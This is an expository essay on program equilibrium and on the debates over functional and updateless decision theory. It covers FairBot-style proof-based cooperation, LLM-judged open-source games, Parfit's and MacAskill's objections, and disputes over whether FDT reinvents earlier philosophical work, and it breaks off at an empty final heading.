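FairBot as described may have to search forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and it implies that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) lists finding the required limit as an open problem.

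Duclaux and colleagues settled what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot and both search for proofs up to the same length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The two searches therefore both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

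Other pairings remain unsolved. Anyone can write a program that singles out one opponent by its text, so no program does best against all others. One such program cooperates with everything except CupodBot. It cooperates with FairBot because it searches for a proof that FairBot is CupodBot and finds none. To cooperate in return, FairBot must find a proof that this search fails. A proof that no short proof exists may itself be long, and nobody knows whether this one would fit within FairBot's limit.

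### Running the other program

Proving anything about a complicated program, such as a large neural network, may be impossible in practice. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that instead runs its opponent and copies the opponent's move. To avoid the endless loop, it cooperates with a small probability without running the opponent.

Suppose the probability is 5 percent. When two of these programs meet, each run has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy that move in turn. A player who always defects would get 1/3 in 95 percent of games and 1 in the other 5 percent, or about 0.37 on average, which is less than the 2/3 he would get by submitting Oesterheld's program too.

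*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the exact-copy program and the programs based on proof and simulation each form a cooperative equilibrium with themselves. They treat other opponents differently:

| Program | Its own copy with an added comment | A program that always cooperates | A program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy | defects | defects | defects |
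| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Oesterheld's simulator | cooperates | cooperates | usually defects |

Oesterheld's method can fail with three players because each program would have to run the other two. If each run has a 5 percent chance of stopping before it starts any others, it starts 1.9 more runs on average, so the simulations can multiply without end.

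Running the program of just one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help. In an example from Cooper and colleagues with three players, Ann, Beth and Carl, Beth and Carl can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Ann can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If Beth defects, she gets 11, and her payoff falls below 6, to 5, only if Carl also defects and Ann takes 3 from her. So Ann needs to know who defected first. If she runs only Beth's program and sees it defect, Beth may just be punishing Carl.

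Cooper and colleagues keep the simulations from going on forever by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so the process eventually ends. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could limit him to. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based method can reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

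### How much do the players need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that are only partly visible to each other, like Gauthier's translucent people. Each program receives a probability for each opponent it might be facing, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is high enough.

They tested eight programs, including FairBot and CupodBot, in simulated populations where programs that earned more became more common. In one experiment, each program required a probability of at least 80 percent. When the signals removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. These figures apply only to this set of programs and signals, and the sharp threshold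 depends on an assumption about the unsolved pairings. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when the programs can identify each other perfectly.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a more general result. If each player can always replace his program with one that acts differently but looks the same to his opponent, and neither player randomizes over programs, then the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. Information about the other program helps only if it reveals how the program will act.

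### Language models as players

Human programmers have had little success analyzing arbitrary code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and moved at random.

Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 88 percent correctly when they removed comments and class names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

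They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other for ten rounds at a time. After each set of ten, the agents could see the opponent's program and rewrite their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, their programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. Another model judged that the agents responded to the opponent's last program in about 90 percent of their rewrites, but the programs they wrote relied less on reading the opponent's code over time. Tit for tat works without access to code, so this experiment is weak evidence that visible code produces cooperation in a game played once.

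Glass replaced programs with short documents in ordinary prose. One player holds 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy required. Glass tested nine strategies in all 81 pairings. Two other models agreed with Claude's decisions in 79 and 78 of the pairings.

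A strategy called Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored lowest, at 40.4. Mirror is as circular as Gauthier's rule, and when it played itself, the model decided that it should share. Glass attributes this decision to the model rather than the strategy, since sharing and taking are both consistent with the document. Two Mirrors therefore cooperate because the model happens to read them generously, without the theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate.

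### Do these results depend on UDT or FDT?

The results in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* don't require updateless or functional decision theory, though the paper grew partly out of the search for alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory and compares exchanging source code to Newcomb's problem. A program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium among people who choose programs. If one person has submitted FairBot, another can cause it to cooperate by submitting FairBot too, because the first program reads the second. A causal decision theorist therefore has no reason to switch to a defecting program. The same is true of the exact-copy and simulation programs. The programs themselves don't apply a decision theory, since they only carry out their instructions.

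Glass argues that his game rewards functional over causal decision theory, because someone who considers only the effects of each decision would always keep the money. That is true of someone who decides one round at a time, but a causal decision theorist choosing which document to submit can see that its text will affect how others treat him, so he can submit Mirror.

Glass uses FDT to ask what altruistic authors should submit. He treats everyone who wants to maximize total welfare as making a single choice, because they all reason from the same facts to the same conclusion. He also analyzes the authors as individuals who take one another's choices as given. Conditional sharing comes out ahead of unconditional generosity in both analyses, so this example doesn't show that FDT leads to better choices.

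The proof methods are closer to UDT than the idea of equilibrium is. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". The proof-based version of UDT also looks for statements about what follows from its own output. Such statements mislead the agent in the five-and-ten problem, where the "if" clause is false. The program in the paper can't be exploited this way, because whenever it cooperates, the "if" clause is true and the other program must cooperate too.

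When the players can't read each other's programs, as with the twins in sealed rooms, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, but FDT still recommends cooperating. Program equilibrium also assumes that players can't change their programs after others have read them. Submitting a program therefore binds a player, as Schelling's contracts do, so it doesn't settle what Parfit's hitchhiker should do once he is free to keep his money.

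## Why keep to the plan once breaking it pays?

Once Parfit's hitchhiker has reached the city, nothing forces him to hand over the $1,000. His best plan in the desert was to pay on arrival, but it doesn't obviously follow that he should pay now, because a plan worth adopting may include an act that isn't worth doing. Any theory on which people should keep to such a plan needs an answer to this objection, whether it ranks dispositions or the outputs of algorithms.

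### A coconut and a bomb

Parfit (2001) pressed the objection against Gauthier in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. The original version of the Tom and Joe story is set on a desert island. In a momentary lapse, the bomber demands a coconut from a man who has made himself ignore all threats, and refusing will kill them both. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would be irrational for him to ignore this one.

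Gauthier at first thought the islander should ignore the threat. He later added the condition that the islander must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition to ignore threats made his life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that the islander would have died long ago if he hadn't learned to ignore threats, and a rescue party has just landed. The disposition has still made his life go better, so by Gauthier's revised rule he should refuse and die, even though he could hand over one coconut and soon be free.

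Gauthier could instead say that a disposition justifies an act only while the person still benefits from having that disposition. But someone who can break a promise quickly and in secret would be better off, at that moment, without his trustworthiness. Under this rule he may break his word, so Gauthier loses his case for keeping agreements.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) raised the same kind of objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb that will slowly burn him to death if he takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated him to find out which he would take. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted he would take the right one, and left it empty otherwise. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying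 she had predicted he would take the right box. He has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100, while a follower of FDT takes the bomb. If his decision function returns "left" on seeing the bomb, the predictor's simulation almost certainly returned "left" too, so this policy nearly always saves him $100. If he values his life at $10 million, the risk of death costs him about a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent on average. Paying would be the better policy ex ante only if he valued his life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

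The two stories have the same structure:

| | The island | The two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| What the plan normally achieves | nobody threatens him | he saves $100 |
| Why he is in trouble anyway | the bomber's lapse | the predictor's error |
| Cost of keeping to the plan now | his life | his life |
| Cost of breaking it now | a coconut | $100 |

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows exactly what each act would bring should choose the one with the highest utility. The principle is hard to reject when the alternative is burning to death. But it also implies that the hitchhiker should keep his money and that the man in front of a full transparent box should take the extra $1,000. Anyone who would pay the driver therefore rejects the principle and needs another reason to avoid the bomb.

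### Judging the deliberation instead of the act

Gauthier's 1994 test gives such a reason. Taking the bomb would leave the man worse off than if he had never had a plan, so he should pay the $100. But Gauthier still had to defend keeping to a plan in cases where his test requires it, such as drinking the toxin.

Gauthier thought that his critics relied on a false parallel between acts and beliefs. A belief can be useful and still be false, because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. The critics assumed that acts also have an independent standard, which is whether an act makes the person's life go best from then on. They could therefore say that a way of deliberating can benefit a person even though the act it leads to is irrational. Gauthier denied that particular acts have any such standard. In his view, an act is rational if it is supported by the way of deliberating that makes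 a person's life go best. He conceded that his critics' position was consistent.

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou discusses this type of argument, which begins by distinguishing the assessment of acts from the assessment of deliberative procedures. The difficulty is getting from one to the other. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the person performing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. People would benefit from holding this belief, but it would be false. Gauthier had accepted that a demon could reward false beliefs about rationality, so Parfit asks why the benefits of believing that one should keep promises would make that belief true.

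Parfit also extended his story of the robber and the drug. While insane from the drug, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier had replied that the man's crazy acts are useful, since they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit now supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. The burning still results from a disposition that is good for him to have, so Gauthier's earlier theory would call it rational. Parfit concludes that such acts are only side effects of a useful policy, so one can regret them and still accept the policy.

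### Three arguments for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT with arguments from precommitment, the value of information, and utility. The precommitment argument is that followers of CDT and EDT would pay to bind themselves to acts that followers of FDT perform anyway.

In the argument from the value of information, a follower of EDT would like a blindfold before the predictor fills the transparent boxes. If he can't see into box B, he will take it alone, and he expects $990,000. If he can see into it, he will take both boxes whatever he sees, and he expects $11,000. He would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid free information. A follower of FDT would gain nothing from the blindfold.

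Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument from utility gives the other two their force. They would endorse binding or blindfolding oneself if that were needed to get more utility. They favor FDT because its followers get more of what they want. They add that any parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good.

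MacAskill replies that the theory he would want a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. If a long-dead predictor had filled the boxes and MacAskill already knew what was in them, he would hope she followed CDT and took the extra $1,000. In everyday life he would want her to use rules of thumb, because no human brain could do the calculations that any of these theories require.

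In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski answered that UDT, at least, clearly defines success as the highest expected utility according to its own prior. He judges the agent's whole function from observations to acts, of which any one choice is only a part. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to explain how agents end up in it. Of every trillion trillion agents who would take the left box even if they saw a bomb in it, about one sees a bomb and the rest save $100. Demski compares the unlucky one to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds.

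MacAskill objected that this standard would have people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and prefers hummus. Judged by his prior, avocado is still the better choice. Demski replies that the policy to judge is "eat whichever I turn out to like". If the prior chance of preferring avocado is 60 percent, and the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6 and choosing by taste has an expected value of 1. An updateless agent therefore eats hummus. This answers the sandwich objection, where updating and not updating lead to the same choice, but the man looking at the bomb can still ask why he should care about odds that no longer apply to him.

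### Do such agents do better?

Schwarz argues that whether followers of FDT do better depends on which people one compares. The table shows this for the transparent boxes with a 99 percent accurate predictor. An FDT agent takes only box B if he sees it full and both boxes if he sees it empty.

| Agents compared | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| those who see a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
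| those who see an empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| everyone who faces the predictor, on average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Followers of CDT do at least as well in any given situation, but they usually end up in the worse one. Schwarz accepts that the average matters to an engineer building a successful agent, but someone already in a situation has to choose from the options he has. Schwarz thinks a person would be insane not to pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin if he were certain that nobody would ever blackmail him again. Schwarz also admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

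Followers of FDT don't always have the higher average either. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, a case in which the transparent box holds $1,000 and a demon fills the opaque box based on what the agent would do in Newcomb's *original* problem. The demon puts in $1,000,000 if the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if he would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so people who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000 and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

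Suppose an agent will face either the original problem or the Revenge, each with a perfect predictor, and the chance of the Revenge is s. A policy of one-boxing in the original is worth (1 − s) × $1,000,000 + s × $1,000, and a policy of two-boxing is worth (1 − s) × $1,000 + s × $1,001,000. One-boxing is better only if s is below a threshold just under one half. A follower of UDT whose prior made the Revenge more likely than that would take both boxes in the original, just as he would refuse to pay Omega if he had thought No-mega likely enough. Newcomb's Revenge therefore counts against the claim that one-boxers generally do better, but not against Demski's standard, which always refers to a prior.

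Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. That excludes the Revenge, where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to call the Revenge less fair, because in both problems the demon rewards people for a disposition. In his referee report, Schwarz also objects that the two sides will understand "depends" differently. A causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control, so that problem isn't fair either.

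A reader of Schwarz's blog offered a better defense, arguing that people judge one another's characters every day and give opportunities to those they trust, while vengeful demons are rare. That is probably true of human life, but it makes the case for FDT depend on the environment. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so they may cooperate without FDT. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would use CDT and give the agent suitable desires. Someone too proud to pay a blackmailer would refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who knew this would leave him alone.

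Choosing whole plans can also make a causal decision theorist worse off. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, gives an example with two stages:

1. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to one-box. He can take one box, take both, or let a coin decide. The predictor always foresees this choice, but not how the coin will land.
2. Before he sees what he has won, he bets on whether she foresaw how many boxes he took. Betting that she did wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25.

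If he decides one stage at a time, he can take one box, since the other is empty, and then bet that she was right, which gets him $125. If he has to choose the whole plan at once, he can't settle on that one, because assuming the $100 is already there, he would do better to take both boxes and bet that she was wrong, for $175. The only plan he can adopt without wanting a different one is to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong, which gets him $75 on average. Someone who follows FDT would choose the $125 plan at the outset, because they suppose that the prediction varies with their plan, so the loss comes from choosing a whole plan by causal reasoning.

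### Does an earlier self have any authority?

The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that a person's earlier plans give them a special reason to act. On his view, time-slice rationality, what is rational for someone at a given moment depends on their perspective at that moment. Their past and future selves matter to the decision only in the way other people do. Anthony DiGiovanni has used this view to argue against UDT.

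The hitchhiker in the desert and his later self in the city want mostly the same things but know different things, and DiGiovanni sees no neutral standpoint from which to overrule one in favor of the other. If the earlier self can bind the later one, he should. If he can't, his intention to pay doesn't oblige his later self to pay, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. If the driver foresees that the hitchhiker won't pay and leaves him to die, the problem is that the earlier self couldn't bind the later one, and neither need have reasoned badly.

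The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for paying. If he were the hitchhiker, he says, he would gladly rig up a bomb in the desert to blow off his arm if he didn't pay in the city, so he might as well just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the hitchhiker's mother, who values his life as much as he does, meets him and the driver in the city. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to burn it, however glad she is that her son is alive. On the time-slice view, the hitchhiker in the city is in the same position as his mother.

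A defender of plans might say that people act on earlier intentions all the time, since some time always passes between an intention and the act. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes in between. Someone who resolves to go to the gym still has reasons to exercise when he gets there, but the man who sees a full transparent box has learned something decisive. Saying that he is really choosing a policy, and that one-boxing is the best policy, assumes that he should judge policies by the prior, which is the point in dispute.

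DiGiovanni accepts that a person might benefit from convincing himself beforehand that updateless reasoning is correct. But this practical reason requires an earlier self who could benefit, and no one had an earlier self who did not yet know that he existed, or who held Meacham's ur-priors and wanted to bind his later selves to them. DiGiovanni also worries that people mistake intentions for commitments and give up the $1,000 without securing anything in return.

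The argument targets updatelessness, not the view of an agent as a computation. A reader of DiGiovanni's post suggested that a follower of FDT could accept time-slice rationality and still take one box when the boxes are opaque, because he doesn't yet know what is inside. He would take both if he could see the money, and would refuse to pay Omega.

### Commitment without rationality

Elias Schmied proposed in July 2026 that defenders of FDT could avoid much of this dispute by calling their subject "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that binding oneself can be useful. A person could therefore commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He would then act much as FDT prescribes, but he could explain taking the bomb by his earlier commitment, without having to claim that taking it is rational.

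The commenter Kenny welcomed the separation, writing that the rational algorithm to choose "doesn't output the rational act". Utilitarians face a similar conflict between doing the most good with each act and following the rules that do the most good. But Schmied doesn't ultimately accept the proposal, and thinks the act that looks irrational from inside the situation really is the correct one. Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" so early. He would prefer a theory on which people should always do what is rational, and doesn't think anyone has ruled one out.

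A general commitment made for causal reasons also covers fewer cases than FDT, because it can't influence a prediction already made or the choice of an isolated twin. Earlier researchers had studied whether an agent would keep such a commitment, but their agents had to prove that their actions would meet some standard, which led to trouble with Löb's theorem. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximize expected utility.

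### Advice and design

There are three separate questions here: what it is rational to do now, what kind of agent one should build, and what kind of agent an existing agent will commit himself to becoming. Parfit's coconut, Guaranteed Payoffs and time-slice rationality all concern the first. Average payoffs are evidence about the second, where the answer depends on the mix of problems the agent will face, as Newcomb's Revenge shows. The precommitment argument concerns the third, and it matters only when the agent's commitment can still make a difference.

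MacAskill would separate the question of which act is right from the question of what sort of person to be, and answer each by its consequences. He thinks defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but players do better by following maxims about openings and rooks. He therefore thinks FDT is at most a theory of how to make decisions, not a rival to CDT's account of which acts are right.

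Demski draws a similar contrast but resists the conclusion. We can treat decision theory as advice to someone with certain beliefs and options, or as the design of a procedure that must handle a problem. An adviser starts with the man looking at the bomb, while a designer also asks how he got there and how often the procedure will end up there. Demski thinks the designer has the better idea of what a decision problem is, even if it contains only one choice. He also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions that serve common purposes, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other.

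That argument depends on how far the purposes are shared. Demski allows that an agent might care only about the world it turns out to live in, and such an agent could reasonably refuse to pay Omega. Demski also concedes that CDT and EDT have an advantage because they need only the agent's present state of mind. UDT also needs a prior, and its defenders don't know what that prior should contain.

Dai raised a related doubt in a comment on MacAskill's critique. He pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulation sees an empty left box, the agent can safely adopt the policy of taking the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. UDT then gives the answer most people want. But if the simulation sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether he is the simulation or the real person. Suppose he cares only about himself, whichever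 he is. If he is the simulation, he will vanish as soon as he chooses, so his choice makes no difference to him. If he is real, taking the left box will kill him. He should therefore pay the $100.

UDT can't recommend this to him, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't distinguish which person in a history is "me", so the agent has to care about his copies as much as about himself. Dai thought this was acceptable for an AI, since he saw no sense in building one with such selfish values. But he thought it might be a flaw in a theory for humans, who plausibly have them. Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left box before opening his eyes. Dai agreed, but imagined the person replying that he had made no such commitment. Dai didn't know how to answer that, short of showing that the person's values were mistaken.

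## Who has called it a reinvention, and what was the reply?

Since 2009, critics have been telling Yudkowsky and Dai that philosophers got there first. They have meant at least four different things by this:

- *Same verdicts:* an older theory recommends the same acts.
- *Same rule:* it arrives at them by the same calculation.
- *Same justification:* its supporters defend it with the same argument.
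- *Failure to cite:* the newer papers don't give the older ones their due.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Two different rules can both recommend taking one box, and an author who fails to cite an older theory may still have proposed a new theory. The people in this dispute have rarely distinguished the four claims.

### A reader finds Fisher's paper

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky recommended as background an anthology on Newcomb's problem, Marion Ledwig's thesis on the same problem, and Pearl's book on causality. He also chided philosophers who had "blithely decided" that the rational course of action systematically loses.

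A LessWrong reader, Tim Tyler, searched the literature for about 15 minutes and found Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, which dated from about 2002. Tyler thought Fisher had much the same motivations as Yudkowsky and reached many of the same conclusions. He pointed out that Fisher also claimed to get both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion right.

Gary Drescher, who had devised the transparent boxes, gave a case where the verdicts differ, in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. Yudkowsky took up this objection and added one about the rule. Fisher's agent needs some existing way of deciding in order to pick the best disposition, and Yudkowsky asked why the agent should stop there and not go on to evaluate dispositions for choosing dispositions. A follower of TDT chooses an act directly and never has to consider his dispositions. Tyler answered that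 a disposition to acquire a disposition is just another disposition.

In a later thread, another reader complained that Fisher gives only informal guidance for locating the critical point, which he defines as the last natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions before the choice. Tyler thought such a cutoff had a practical advantage, because without one an agent has to search all of space and time for computations that resemble his own.

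Yudkowsky eventually lost patience and told Tyler that 15 minutes of searching was not enough to compare the theories. He wrote that people had been discussing dispositions and precommitment since Newcomb's problem appeared, and that many had called for a theory that recommends taking one box and permits smoking. The hard part, he said, was producing something reasonably formal. He claimed credit for the idea of putting uncertainty about the results of computations into a causal graph and then intervening on those results. Tyler replied that he could hardly have recognized what was new in a theory that existed only as notes. Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript didn't entirely fix this. One reader complained that it broke off before the end and had only one entry in its bibliography.

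Tyler had good evidence that Fisher's and Yudkowsky's theories had similar motivations and largely similar verdicts, but not that they used the same rule. Fisher's theory has nothing like Yudkowsky's node for the result of a computation, which is why the two theories give different verdicts about the agent who isn't born yet. But the exchange also shows that Yudkowsky knew about Fisher's paper in 2009.

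### The "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology"

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (August 2010) makes a different comparison. It identifies a common assumption on LessWrong as Gauthier's position, namely that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. Chappell called the approach behind it the "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology", in which one first finds out which agents leave with the most money and only then decides what counts as reasonable.

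Chappell wanted to show that Parfit's objections to Gauthier also applied to Yudkowsky. He wasn't complaining about credit. If a demon tortured everyone whose rationality exceeded some low minimum, people would be better off being irrational, but that wouldn't make irrational choices reasonable.

One reader answered that TDT and UDT are meant for situations where the world responds to what a person would do, not why. The demon responds to how people think, so the demon case is outside their scope. Yudkowsky and Soares later made the same restriction by limiting their claims to fair problems. Under this reply, the shared justification still holds, but in fewer cases.

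Another reader, Perplexed, thought that ordinary game theory already covered Chappell's examples. In Perplexed's view, Joe needs Tom to *believe* that Joe will ignore threats. Tom will then choose his own strategy accordingly, and the two can be in a Nash equilibrium. Perplexed also accused Dai of condescending to Aumann and colleagues in his post on the absent-minded driver, since they had never abandoned the best plan as the solution. Dai said he had meant no disrespect. He had been trying to work out how the LessWrong approach might be superior, because otherwise the most likely explanation was that "we're all deluded in thinking that we're making progress."

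Muehlhauser (2012) then widened the argument beyond decision theory in *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, which matched Yudkowsky's essays to earlier academic work. He traced Yudkowsky's notion of "belief in belief" to Dennett, for example, and found that Yudkowsky's theory of ethics had much in common with those of Frank Jackson and Peter Railton. Yudkowsky objected that Muehlhauser was being far too charitable about what academics had already done. By that standard, he wrote, someone could one day wrongly credit him with inventing all later work in epistemology and decision theory. This is a fair warning about loose resemblances, but it doesn't answer a complaint about citations, because authors ought to mention work that resembles theirs even if it falls short of it.

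### A referee's complaint

In a referee report he published in 2018, Schwarz wrote that FDT closely resembles Fisher's theory and the one in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and that similar cases had motivated both. He complained that "Neither is mentioned" and asked Yudkowsky and Soares to explain how FDT relates to them. He didn't say that FDT was identical to either theory.

Schwarz judged the paper on whether it made a significant point, was clearly written, was correctly placed in the literature, and supported its claims with coherent arguments. He thought it met only the first standard. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it.

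In his report, Schwarz also considered whether FDT might be a form of CDT. In several passages, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to evaluate an act by asking what would happen if the agent performed it, which is how many causal decision theorists define expected utility. Schwarz wrote that if they meant this, they should present FDT as a special case of CDT, but he concluded that they couldn't have meant it. A follower of FDT refuses to pay blackmail partly because people who refuse seldom receive threats, so he gives weight to situations in which there is nothing to refuse. He can't do that by asking only what would happen if he refused. Schwarz's report therefore supports the view that FDT and CDT are different rules, and it advises Yudkowsky and Soares to state theirs as a supposition about what FDT recommends.

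### What the papers cite

In the May 2018 version of the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares write that many people have explored ideas reminiscent of FDT, and they list Spohn, Meacham, Drescher, Gauthier, Dai and Yudkowsky himself. They describe their contribution as a single simple rule that lets an agent outperform both CDT and EDT without special adjustments for each problem. In its anonymized manuscript, *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls FDT novel and attributes related ideas to Spohn, Meacham, Gauthier "and others".

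| Earlier work | FDT paper (May 2018) | *Cheating Death in Damascus* (manuscript) |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter's columns on superrationality | not cited | not cited |
| Gauthier, *Morals by Agreement* | not cited | not cited |
| McClennen on resolute choice | not cited | not cited |
| Gauthier, "Assure and Threaten" | cited | cited |
| Fisher on dispositions | not cited | not cited |
| Meacham on binding | cited | cited |
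| Spohn's case for one-boxing | cited | cited |

McClennen's name does appear in both, but only as an editor of the 1978 volume that contains an article by Gibbard and Harper.

Schwarz was therefore right about Fisher and about Gauthier's book. But Yudkowsky and Soares did not ignore Gauthier in the May 2018 version of their paper, though Schwarz's report might give that impression. That version, which may not be the one Schwarz refereed, cites Gauthier's 1994 article, in which he no longer rested his argument on dispositions.

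The omission of Fisher is harder to excuse, since Yudkowsky had discussed the theory nine years earlier. Their references include Dai's LessWrong post and Yudkowsky's own unfinished manuscript, so they weren't citing only work from journals and academic presses. The omission also affects the claim that opens their conclusion, which is that FDT shows, contrary to Gibbard and Harper, that one general rule can recommend both one-boxing and smoking. Tyler had written on LessWrong that Fisher claimed this for his own theory.

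The paper also omits Hofstadter, which is odd because it opens with twins in a prisoner's dilemma, and in 2010 Yudkowsky had presented TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's idea of superrationality.

Defenders of FDT largely accepted the criticism about citation. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why academics were so skeptical, a member of MIRI's staff guessed that Schwarz's complaints about Fisher and Gauthier were "completely legitimate", though he found Schwarz's criticisms of the theory itself unpersuasive. Another supporter of FDT wrote that the paper "does a poor job of contextualizing itself" because AI researchers with less knowledge of the philosophical literature had written it. This supporter placed MIRI's work alongside that of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham in the success-first approach Greene had described, which comes close to accepting Chappell's point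 about a shared justification. The supporter thought UDT had strengthened the approach, because there was now a strong case that one theory outperformed both CDT and EDT.

### "Clearly academia has some blind spots, but how big?"

In a short LessWrong post, Dai found it curious that academics had neither adopted nor rediscovered his ideas, and he asked how big their blind spots were. He had already expressed doubts in 2023 about whether UDT was on the right track.

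Sami Petersen pointed out that academic counterparts of UDT had existed since the early 1990s, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introductory article on dynamic choice describes resolute choice. Petersen suggested that academics might therefore ask, in turn, how big LessWrong's blind spots were.

In a fuller answer, Sylvester Kollin wrote that academics ignored UDT mainly because nobody had stated it rigorously or published a paper on it. Kollin quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had said much the same on a podcast. Greaves was unsure "whether there's genuinely a competitor to decision theory on the table" or only some intriguing ideas that might lead to one. Kollin also found it unclear how far UDT differed from resolute choice and Meacham's cohesive decision theory. For the other half of the theory, which views the agent as an algorithm, Kollin recommended reading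 Spohn, Fisher and Poellinger.

Dai thought the charge was unfair. Philosophers had published the component ideas, but as far as he knew nobody had combined them in one theory before *Cheating Death in Damascus*. That article cited Meacham and Spohn, and he had forgotten them. He was confident that the combination was new because work on the article must have included a literature search, and he would have been told about anything very similar. The journal's reviewers also hadn't required the article to use the name of an existing theory.

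Neither reason is strong. Both FDT papers leave out Fisher and McClennen, whatever search preceded them, and Schwarz, as a reviewer of the longer paper, had said that FDT closely resembled two existing theories. But neither Petersen nor Kollin named an earlier theory that combined both ideas. Kollin translated UDT into academic terms by joining Meacham's way of ranking strategies to Spohn's version of CDT. The translation needed the work of two philosophers, which supports Dai on this point.

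It doesn't support Dai's original post, which said that academics had rediscovered none of his ideas. Kollin objected that Dai wrote as though he had never considered that he might be the one reinventing something. Dai replied that the blind spot he meant was academics' failure to see the combination as the most promising direction in decision theory. Kollin asked what was so special about it, since philosophers have many other questions to work on, such as how people should decide when they may later become aware of new possibilities. Dai answered that the combination had at first seemed to solve many problems at once, but that he and others then kept finding new problems in it with no clear fix. He said he had expected at least some academics to feel the same excitement and puzzlement.

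If Greaves is right that nobody has said exactly what UDT is, it is as hard to show that McClennen or Meacham already had it as to show that it is new. Most of the vagueness is in the "mathematical intuition" that supplies the theory's probabilities. Dai's rule for ranking policies is explicit enough to compare with Meacham's formula.

### Which older theory is the closest?

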